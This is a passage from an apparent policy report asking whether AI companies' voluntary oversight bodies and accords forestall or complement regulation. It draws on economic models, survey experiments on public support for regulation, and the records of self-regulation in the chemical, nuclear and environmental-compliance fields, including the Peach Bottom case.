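Officials may also put less effort into a bill once a company has acted. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a company that first restrains itself. A regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement with the company and, if that fails, asks the legislature for a law. The regulator can make passage more likely by gathering evidence and making the case, but this takes effort. The more the company has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator puts in less effort.

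A company's restraint can displace law and still make people safer. Suppose a regulator must put in effort equivalent to 10*p*² units of safety to give a law a probability *p* of passing. If the company does nothing, the law would add 10 units of safety, and the regulator does best to work until *p* is 50%. If the company has already provided 4 units, the law would add only 6, and the best *p* is 30%. Expected safety still rises from 5 to 5.8 units, because the public keeps the company's 4 units if the bill fails.

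The result reverses if the regulator can settle for a negotiated agreement. The company negotiates because of the threat of law, and restraining itself early weakens that threat. In this example, if the company's costs rise with the square of safety, the most safety it will accept falls from 7.1 units to 6.4. A company that foresees the negotiation will restrain itself early only if doing so gets it a cheaper agreement. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation improves welfare when only a law can follow and reduces it when an agreement follows, and they obtain the same results with several companies. However, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare if officials can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes.

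American AI policy has roughly followed the worse sequence. Anthropic and OpenAI had embedded oversight bodies before six companies negotiated the voluntary accord of September 2026. The comparison is loose because the regulator in the model wants a strict rule and would work for one, whereas the administration had little interest in regulation to begin with.

### Offering a committee instead of a standard

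Outsiders can measure whether a factory has kept a promise to cut its emissions by 40%, but they cannot observe *s* when a developer creates a safety committee, because the committee will decide later what to do. Even the company may not know *s*, since a committee with real independence may be stricter or more lenient than management expected.

A committee's early decisions may also give a misleading impression of *s*. Suppose it provides 6 units of safety when caution requires little sacrifice from the company and only 1 when caution requires a lot. If 60% of decisions are of the first kind, the average is 4, enough to forestall the law in the original example. But if those decisions come first, observers will see a record of 6. They may overestimate the committee just before the company faces the decisions for which they most wanted a law.

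Careful advocates would discount an offer they cannot check. Suppose half of all companies with a committee deliver 6 units and the other half deliver 2, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Advocates who know these odds will value any committee at 4. That is right on average, but it leads them to forgo a campaign against the companies that deliver 2 and to undervalue those that deliver 6. A company with a strong committee therefore has a reason to let outsiders inspect it. Secrecy should lower the value that outsiders put on the offer, though it does not prove that a committee is weak, since companies also have commercial and security reasons for it.

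A committee with discretion has an advantage over a fixed standard because it can ask for a different test when a new AI model has a danger that the promised test cannot detect. The economic models omit this advantage because they hold *s* constant. A committee that can raise *s* as the danger grows may be worth more than a larger promise that cannot change, but it can also lower *s* when a competitor releases a better AI model.

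A company can reduce its offer without any breach if a law becomes less likely to pass. At a 50% chance of passage, the company must offer 4 to forestall a campaign. At 40% it needs to offer only 2.5, and at 30% it can offer nothing, because the campaign's expected gain of 3 no longer exceeds its cost. Lyon and Maxwell exclude this possibility by treating the company's restraint as an irreversible investment. A chimney filter is a reasonable example, since removing it would not recover its cost. A committee is easier to weaken, because managers can cut its staff or its access to information.

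Legal protections make the Trust and the SSC harder to revoke than an ordinary company policy, but those protections preserve the bodies' formal powers better than their willingness to use them.

In Glachant's model, the only penalty for a company that breaks its promise is the law that the promise postponed. Suppose the law would cost the company 100, including lobbying, and the company values a cost in the next period at 80% of the same cost today. It will keep a promise that costs up to 80 and break a more expensive one. It will sign either, because even a broken promise postpones the law, which lowers the law's present cost from 100 to 80. No one can therefore tell from its signature whether it intends to comply. A developer that expects the next year to decide its place in the market would value delay even more, and would break promises that a more patient company would keep.

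A weak legislature gives officials more reason to accept a voluntary agreement, but it also reduces the punishment for breaking it. In the simplest version of Glachant's model, agreements have the greatest advantage over law when lobbyists have moderate influence on the legislature.

Keeping the threat of regulation in place would help. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, study a policy that lets farmers cut pollution voluntarily but taxes them if they miss a goal set in advance. A legislature could similarly pass an AI statute that imposes stricter duties if a developer weakens its oversight committee or fails an outside test. Advocates would then need to campaign only once. The trigger would be hard to choose, because one based on the committee's formal abolition would miss a committee that had stopped objecting.

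### Rivals, catastrophes and bodies that want a law

The basic models assume one company, or an industry that acts as one. With several developers, each would prefer that the others do what is needed to forestall the law. Suppose the law would require 10 units, split evenly between two developers, at a cost of one per unit. If the law has an even chance of passing, its expected cost to each developer is 2.5. They can forestall it by providing 2 units each, which leaves both better off. But neither will provide all 4 units alone, because that would cost more than risking the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies may still have an incentive to join an industry-wide agreement while others free-ride.

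This makes it harder for a single developer's committee to forestall a law for the whole industry, at least by satisfying well-informed advocates. An accord that covers six companies is better suited to forestalling one. The number of participants may also matter because Malhotra (2019) reports that, in experiments, it affected people's support for regulation more than the extent of each company's efforts did.

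Rivalry can also lead a company to seek a law. *Regulation* describes how DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, promised in 1988 to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments agreed to phase them out altogether by 2000. DuPont gained the most from the stricter rule because it had a lead in developing substitutes. Its promise had shown governments that a phase-out was feasible. A developer that already pays for strict safety reviews might likewise support a law that makes its rivals pay for them. Its oversight committee would then complement regulation, even if the company's motive was entirely commercial.

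Catastrophic harm changes the welfare calculation more than anything else. Suppose advocates bear only a tenth of the harm that a law would prevent, and people who take no part in the politics, such as foreigners and future generations, bear the rest. The advocates value their own share at 10 units and act as before. When they accept the company's offer of 4, they lose 1 unit of safety but save 3 in campaign costs, for a net gain of 2. Everyone else loses 9. The bargain therefore leaves the world 7 units worse off, even though both parties gain from it.

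Adding up units of safety can also mislead in this setting. If one developer provides 4 units and its rival provides none, the total is 4, but the rival's model may still cause a disaster. Lyon's argument that activists can return later also fails if a disaster is the first clear evidence that restraint was inadequate.

All these models treat the company's restraint as a substitute for law, so each unit the company provides reduces the value of a statute. That assumption is reasonable for pollution, but an embedded body can also supply evidence, or its members can tell legislators that they need legal backing. Suppose the committee in the original example still provides 4 units, but its members' testimony raises a bill's chance of passing from 50% to 80%. The expected gain from a campaign is now 0.8(10 − 4) = 4.8, so advocates campaign, and expected safety rises to 8.8. To forestall the law,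 the company would have to raise its offer from 4 units to 6.25.

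## Experiments on whether voluntary restraint lowers demand for regulation

The models of forestalling assume that people who want a law will want it less once companies have restrained themselves. Researchers can test that assumption with survey experiments, in which they tell people about a company's voluntary action and ask whether they support a law. They then compare the answers with those of people who heard nothing, or with the same people's earlier answers. Most of these experiments concern the environment, and the results conflict.

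### A test on voters, activists and officials

The main evidence that voluntary action lowers demand for regulation comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which surveyed voters, environmental activists and government officials. The activists came from the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and from a petition on the social network Care2 urging Congress to act on climate change.

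| Sample | Date | Respondents | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | October–December 2013 | 2,374 | Emails to members, donors and subscribers to action alerts |
| Petition signers | February 2014 | 1,722 | 16% of the signers who received an email |
| US public | April 2014 | 1,708 | Quotas for gender, age, education and race |
| Officials, first sample | August–October 2015 | 923 | 9% of those invited |
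| Officials, second sample | October 2016 | 608 | 6% of those invited |

The questions covered six issues: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, plastic packaging, wind turbines that kill birds, and neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that may harm bees. Activists answered questions about three of these, chosen at random, and members of the public about two.

On tuna, for example, respondents read that some people wanted the government to ban sales because stocks were very low, and that others opposed a ban because it would eliminate jobs. They said whether they wanted the ban, then answered again supposing that tuna companies had voluntarily agreed to stay out of some of the waters where the fish live. This programme covered either all the companies or half of them, and either 40% of the waters or 20%. Respondents then considered the same programme with the other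 level of participation and answered a third time.

The voluntary step always fell short of the law. Car makers would promise 40 or 50 miles per gallon, while the law would require 60. Insecticide makers would train farmers to protect bees, and in the more ambitious version they would also stop selling to growers of crops that attract bees. The law would ban the insecticides altogether.

Malhotra and colleagues found that relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek the stricter law. They converted answers on a seven-point scale into a score from 0 to 100, so each step is worth about 17 points. The table shows how activists' support changed on the first issue they saw. "First scenario" leaves out the third answer, which respondents gave after considering a different level of participation.

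| Voluntary programme | Audubon, all answers | Audubon, first scenario | Petition, all answers | Petition, first scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, more ambitious | −20 | −19 | −19 | −21 |
| All companies, less ambitious | −16 | −17 | −13 | −13 |
| Half the companies, more ambitious | −3 | −8 | −1 | −3 |
| Half the companies, less ambitious | −3 | −6 | 0 | −3 |

These effects are large for a few sentences, especially among people who had joined a conservation group or signed a petition. But a 20-point fall is only a little more than one step on the scale, so many of these activists may have become less enthusiastic without changing sides. Some probably did change sides, because Malhotra and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they counted the activists who supported each law instead of averaging the scores.

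Activists cared more about how many companies took part than about how much each one did. Among Audubon affiliates, using all answers, moving from half the industry to all of it lowered support by a further 13 to 17 points. Making the programme more ambitious lowered support by at most 4 points. An industry that wants to calm its critics might therefore do better to recruit the remaining companies than to promise more. These results differ from the economic models, in which advocates respond to the amount of safety they get.

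The officials' responses matter most for legislation, but the samples contain few people who could influence a national law. About three-quarters of the first sample and 80% of the second worked in local government, and council member was the most common job title in the first. Only about 100 people in the first sample and fewer than 40 in the second worked at the federal level. The effects in the first sample did not vary much by level of government, though 100 federal officials are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

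The respondents also had to assume that the companies would do exactly what they had agreed to do. In the terms of the economic models, this tests an offer that the company fully delivers, whereas real voters and officials have to guess whether it will.

### Does every company have to take part?

In an earlier version of their article, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported that voluntary programmes lowered demand for regulation only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published version, they made the more cautious claim that the effect was strongest when all the companies joined, which fits the results for activists better.

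The order of the scenarios explains much of the difference. Half of the respondents considered the industry-wide programme first. A programme covering half the industry then seemed worthless to Audubon affiliates in that group, and they supported the law about as much as if no company had acted. Affiliates who considered the half-industry programme first lowered their support by 6 points for the more ambitious version and 3 for the less ambitious one. Petition signers showed the same pattern.

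Outside a survey, people rarely hear about a universal programme just before they hear about a partial one, so the first-scenario results better indicate how people would react to a real programme that covers half an industry. They suggest a reduction of 3 to 8 points among activists, compared with 13 to 21 points for a programme that covers the whole industry.

The experiments tested only two levels of participation, half the companies in an industry and all of them. They cannot show whether the effect grows steadily as companies join or jumps when the last one does, or what happens when only one company in six acts.

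### When a company's promise raises support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested whether public support for legislation rises or falls when companies adopt a politically contested practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs. People may conclude that the private sector is managing the problem and no law is necessary, or that the problem is real and needs a law. The two studies found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe a similar finding from earlier work as a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives. A plausible reason is that people who distrust regulation as a burden on business worry less when a business has already accepted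 the burden.

The two papers cover different kinds of law, which may explain much of the conflict. Dana and Nadler considered laws that would require a practice companies had already adopted. A company that sells only cage-free eggs has shown that it can be done, so requiring the same of its competitors may look feasible and fair. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary step. Training farmers to use an insecticide safely does not show that they could manage without it, and it gives people a reason to think a ban is unnecessary.

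The number of companies taking part may also matter. One company's promise doesn't bind its competitors, so there would still be much for a law to regulate.

The choice of respondents could also contribute to the difference in results. Dana and Nadler studied the public, while the other experiments studied activists, who already knew about the problem and wanted action. A corporate announcement could hardly raise the activists' awareness, but it could still persuade them that the problem was under control.

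### Tests with real companies and real promises

Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to represent the American population. They used promises that real companies had made. They also registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for an interesting result.

In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste and others did not. Some also learned that the company supported or opposed a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles. Both statements were true because Coca-Cola had taken different sides in different places. Reading about the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. It improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but did not make the company meaningfully more persuasive when it supported or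 opposed the bill.

People thought better of the company, but their demand for regulation did not fall. This is some evidence against the claim that voluntary measures displace law by making companies seem more legitimate.

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth endorsed, and read arguments against regulation. They then rated a ban on lawn and garden use, a complete ban and a labelling requirement.

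Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared different people, and by about 5 when they compared each person's answers before and after. The 3-point rise is a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. Kim and colleagues call the change statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

The total effect may be small because a voluntary programme can prompt two opposing reactions in the same person. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose the regulations, and people who believed this tended to support regulation more. But they also thought the problem was already being fixed, and people who believed that tended to support regulation less.

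The experiment also offers some evidence about why the earlier papers conflict. Walmart acted alone, and average support did not fall even though one of the three proposed laws was a complete ban. This suggests that a single company's action does little to reduce demand even for strict laws, and that participation matters more than the kind of law. The evidence is indirect because Kim and colleagues did not set out to compare those two explanations.

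Finally, they repeated the test in which a whole industry acts and found no effect in the full sample. Some participants passed a manipulation check, a question that shows whether a treatment registered as intended. Among them, support fell by less than 2 points, and that result was only marginally significant. This is better evidence about the general public than the original finding because the sample was large, the plan was public in advance, and the issue was one where the original effect had been strongest.

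Kim and colleagues did not test activists or officials, so their findings do not overturn the results for those groups. They note that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly, or lead campaigners to target companies instead of laws. In the economic models, advocates decide whether to pay for a campaign, so their reaction matters more than that of a voter who has never thought about the issue.

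### Evidence from Switzerland

In November 2018, a Swiss team led by the political scientist Thomas Bernauer surveyed more than 3,000 Swiss citizens about Swiss companies' operations abroad, which voters can hardly observe. Between 70 and 80% of the ecological footprint of Swiss consumption falls abroad. *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019) reports that most respondents favoured strict legislation. Support was highest for a proposal to make companies liable for damage to people and the environment in other countries.

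Bernauer's team also asked whether voluntary measures could soften this demand. The project was part of the research programme NRP 73, whose page *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives* lists a 2021 article by Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer. According to its title, voluntary initiatives "can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad". Swiss voters cannot easily inspect a foreign mine, just as almost no one outside an AI company can inspect its safety decisions. Voluntary measures might reassure people more in such cases because they have little else to go on.

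*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports a newer Swiss experiment with better measures of political behaviour. Shortly before a real referendum on a climate law, some people were offered the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The experiment measured support for climate regulation through political donations as well as voting intentions, and donations are more convincing than survey answers because they cost money. The offer did not reduce support. If anything, support rose slightly, and a replication in Britain gave similar results. The experiment concerns people's own investments rather than a company's restraint, so it tests only the broader worry that private action makes people feel the problem is being dealt with.

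### What people want from AI regulation

No survey experiment appears to have tested whether voluntary AI safety measures change support for AI law, and none seems to have covered the Trust, the SSC or any similar body. The closest AI studies, from 2025 and 2026, examine who should write the rules, whom people trust and how they react to a company's safeguards.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents in every country strongly agreed that AI requires regulation, and support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents then compared pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

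Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but they preferred government over technology firms to write the rules for AI by only about 3 points. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese favoured government, Brazilians slightly favoured the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents wanted government to write the rules for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference about who should write them for AI in the workplace.

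Critics of self-governance should find the small gap worrying, because a public that strongly wants rules but only mildly cares who writes them might accept a company's own arrangements as good enough. Even the less popular options, including regulation developed by technology firms, received average ratings above the scale's midpoint.

But the survey question was about who would develop the regulation, and respondents may have imagined binding rules that companies draft and the state enforces. That would be close to enforced self-regulation, which is far stricter than a committee a company sets up for itself. The survey also covered AI at work, in policing and in war, and people might feel differently about a model that could cause a catastrophe.

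Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, but trust in technology firms was not significantly related to support. This agrees with the Coca-Cola experiment, in which a better reputation did not lower demand for a law. These results suggest that a safety committee would reduce demand for regulation mainly by making AI seem less dangerous, and that making its owner seem more honest would do little. A committee that publicly blocked a dangerous model could easily increase demand instead. However, Lundgren and Tallberg's results are correlations, and a committee might change both how risky people think AI is and how much they trust the company.

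The evidence on other kinds of trust is mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted the government were more supportive of both mild and strict AI regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link. The difference may come from the questions asked, since supporting a particular policy is different from agreeing that AI requires regulation. The 2025 paper also reports that high trust in AI may reduce support for intervention.

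*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked participants to imagine working at a technology company whose largest model had come to have subjective experience. Some were told that the company had safeguards against painful experiences in the model, some were told that it had none, and others were told nothing about safeguards. Among members of the public, 42% of those told nothing gave a supportive answer, compared with 21% of those told there were no safeguards. People who were told nothing may have assumed that a large company would have some protections. If people assume the same about safety oversight, they will learn little from the announcement of a committee. The experiment did not ask about support for a law, so it cannot directly test whether such an announcement lowers demand for regulation.

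### Applying the results to oversight bodies

The environmental programmes promised things that people could picture: fewer dead birds, more recycled plastic, a part of the ocean closed to fishing. The Trust and the SSC offer a procedure, which may reassure people less than a concrete promise. But the reassurance could last longer, because people would have no target by which to judge whether the procedure had failed.

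Internal oversight bodies probably have only a weak effect on demand for regulation, at least for now, because few developers seem to have them. Two prominent developers do, but their competitors may have nothing comparable. Industry-wide promises about conduct are more common. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies that signed commitments to the White House in 2023, and companies made further voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. These promises are much more like the programmes in the experiments than the Trust is.

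The gap in participation may soon narrow, because the six companies in the September accord plan to set up board committees. These committees need not have the powers of the SSC or the Trust, but a busy legislator may not notice the difference. The activists' responses suggest that six weak committees could reduce demand for regulation more than two strong ones.

The effect also depends on which law people have in mind, so an embedded body could complement a modest law and displace a stronger one. If a bill would require every developer to have a safety committee, an existing committee shows that the requirement is practical, and Dana and Nadler's results suggest that support for the bill could rise. If a bill would let a regulator halt models, opponents can point to the same committee as a reason the power is unnecessary.

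Everyone in an experiment's treatment group reads about the programme, but most people will never hear of these bodies. If hearing about a safety committee lowers a person's support for regulation by 8 points, the largest effect in the activists' table for half an industry, and one adult in 20 has heard of such a committee, average support falls by 0.4 points. Activists and legislative staff are much more likely to know about the Trust and the SSC, but also more likely to know the weaknesses of these bodies.

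Support expressed in surveys does not easily become legislation. Americans are among the strongest supporters of AI regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, yet Congress has passed no frontier AI law. If that much support has not produced a statute, losing a point or two of it is unlikely to prevent one. A change of mind among a few dozen congressional staff could matter far more. An experiment could test for such a change by describing a safety committee to half of them and asking all of them about the bills now before Congress.

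## The record of self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

Chemical makers, nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers have policed themselves for decades. Researchers have measured some of the results in emissions and accidents, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the failures. This record is good evidence about how private oversight performs with and without a strong regulator behind it, but weaker evidence about whether private oversight prevented new laws.

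### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls showing that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little by itself to reverse the decline.

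In October 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing" reductions in waste, but a company could technically comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to check.

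The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

Each member benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it does its share of the work. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified this collective action problem in the programme early on. But a code without penalties might still work if companies shame laggards at meetings, teach each other better methods or come to take pollution more seriously.

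King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and product type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate.

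Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, and so were companies that polluted more than similar ones. After 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Once the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

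When King and Lenox looked instead at companies that joined or left during the period, they found no statistically significant change in performance. Few companies joined or left, so this test was weak. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. Members might also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully.

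A larger problem is that companies chose whether to join. A company that expects to have trouble cutting its pollution may join for protection, and the programme will then appear to have caused the trouble. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect what a particular plant emits. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey may push Dow to join the programme. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too, although the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change how that plant operates.

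"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant cut its pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

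That figure is probably less reliable than it looks. The earlier draft used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, and its main estimate was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 2% less pollution to 12% more. The safe conclusion is that Responsible Care did not noticeably reduce its members' emissions, but it is unclear whether it increased them.

The results for accidents were different. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even using the smaller estimate, the economists put the savings at $180 million a year.

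One plausible explanation for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Private oversight may work best against dangers that would hurt the company anyway. A frontier developer's safety committee might likewise be better at preventing model theft than at preventing harm to people outside the company.

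#### Adding outside auditors

From 2005, the association required third-party certification of compliance. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents.

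These results give reason to doubt that the auditors in the September 2026 accord will make AI companies' promises reliable. King and Lenox had argued for penalties that "informed outsiders" administer. A certifier is an outsider and may be well informed, but certification doesn't create a penalty. The certifier may also examine the management system more closely than the pollution.

#### Did the code forestall a law?

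Chemical companies were already subject to environmental law when Responsible Care began, and stricter law followed. The draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cites a scholar named Givel, who studied the association's confidential documents and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was its aim, it at least partly failed, because in November 1990, thirteen months after the programme began, the United States amended the Clean Air Act to make plants match the best pollution controls in their category.

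Perhaps the amendments would have been stricter without the programme. We cannot tell from the statistical studies, because they compare members with non-members, and stricter amendments would have applied to both equally.

There is some evidence that self-regulation gave the chemical industry legitimacy. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed a new self-regulatory institution. Outsiders had apparently stopped blaming the whole industry for one company's failure. Some of this confidence may have been deserved, since members may have had fewer accidents. On emissions, though, the industry gained a better reputation without any measurable improvement attributable to the programme.

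### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives penalties for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which ones kept their promises to regulate themselves.

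Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Inspections therefore made self-policing work better. If an agency cut back its inspections because companies had promised to inspect themselves, the companies would be less likely to keep that promise.

Explicit threats had the opposite effect. Facilities followed through less often on promises made under a specific threat of punishment. This complicates but does not contradict the enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates if that fails. A company facing a penalty has a strong reason to make a promise but less reason to keep it once the danger has passed, while routine inspection gives it a continuing reason to follow through.

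OpenAI's agreement with California falls somewhere between the two cases. The company accepted conditions on the SSC while it needed the attorney general to allow its restructuring, so its commitment was closer to a promise made under threat than to a spontaneous one. But the agreement also gives the attorney general continuing rights, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that this continuing supervision will matter more than the original pressure.

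Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. This is a serious limitation, because better self-policing would do the most good at these facilities. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

In this case, private oversight came after the law and operated under it. The study can't show what self-policing would achieve where no law exists, or whether the promises made legislators less interested in new rules. Regulators also choose which facilities to watch, so closely watched facilities may differ from the rest in ways the data do not capture. And the people doing the policing worked for the facility, whereas the Trust and the SSC are supposed to be independent of management.

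### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a strong public regulator, already licensed reactors and could close them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of INPO, treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' situation after the accident, when one company's mistake could ruin all of them.

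To evaluate a plant, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities. The team watches the plant's staff at work and compares what it sees with written performance objectives. It records each shortcoming with a recommendation, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). At the end of the visit, the team meets with the utility's senior executives to report its findings. If a plant does badly, INPO returns sooner than usual.

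INPO keeps its reports confidential and has no power to shut a reactor. It relies on embarrassment among peers and on two outside institutions, the industry's insurer and the NRC. The insurer required utilities to share INPO's reports with it as a condition of cover. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered it to close.

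#### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania is the best-documented test of this arrangement. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a long account of the case to a board committee at Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator. Austin, an executive at the company, forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter in which management accepted full responsibility (Austin 1988).

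| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds "clear evidence of declining performance" and tells the chief executive |
| January 1986 | INPO gives the plant its lowest rating |
| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company $200,000 over operators' errors |
| November 1986 | INPO raises the rating by one step, and the NRC's chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut after reports that operators slept on shift |
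| September 1987 | INPO again gives the plant its lowest rating |
| January 1988 | INPO appeals to the board and asks the company to show its letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

INPO had correctly identified the underlying problem, weak supervision and managers who would not confront it, more than two years before the shutdown. This supports the claim that private overseers can detect problems early. But the company did not fix the problem, and INPO could not force it to. Pate described the management as "defensive from the top down". At a meeting in October 1987, after the plant had closed, the chief executive asked in effect why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

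The NRC, a public regulator with the power to close the plant, had seen much of what INPO saw, and it also waited. It explained its 1986 fine by citing a pattern of inattention and a "generally complacent attitude" among the operations staff.

The information that finally led to Peach Bottom's shutdown came from six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to management and, when that had no effect, told the NRC. When INPO later gained access to the company's interviews, after strong resistance, it found reports of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

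Peach Bottom is a poor example of INPO using the regulator as a threat, at least before the shutdown. The NRC acted on the engineers' reports, and INPO's request to share its letter came nine months later. The case is a better argument for protecting people who report what they see on the job, because six contractors on the night shift see how staff normally behave, while staff behave better in front of periodic visitors.

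Pate's letter also criticized the company's recovery plan, which added quality inspectors to every shift, expanded a review board and provided outside experts to advise a new nuclear committee of the board of directors. Pate thought some of these measures were necessary but that together they were excessive, because they weakened the responsibility of the managers who ran the plant. An AI company's safety committee could have the same effect if product managers begin to treat safety as the committee's job.

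#### A private body in place of a public rule

Displacement is clearer in the nuclear industry than in the chemical industry. In 1982 Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set requirements for training nuclear plant staff. In 1985 the NRC instead issued a non-binding policy that relied on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, to accredit the utilities' training programmes. A campaign group sued, and in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990) a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993.

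Here the NRC cited private oversight as its reason for not making rules, and the rules came years later than they otherwise might have. The NRC was responsible for that choice, however. INPO's programme may well have trained operators better than a hurried regulation would have, and the 1993 rule allowed it to continue.

*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO was campaigning against the NRC and chose quotations that supported its case, but this one came from inside the agency. Even a regulator with ample legal power can use a capable private body as an excuse to do less.

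It is hard to establish how much INPO improved safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company usually joins a programme at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The NRC also changed its own practices after Three Mile Island, and every operator had just seen how quickly an accident could destroy a valuable reactor. Rees's case for INPO therefore depends on a close study of how it worked.

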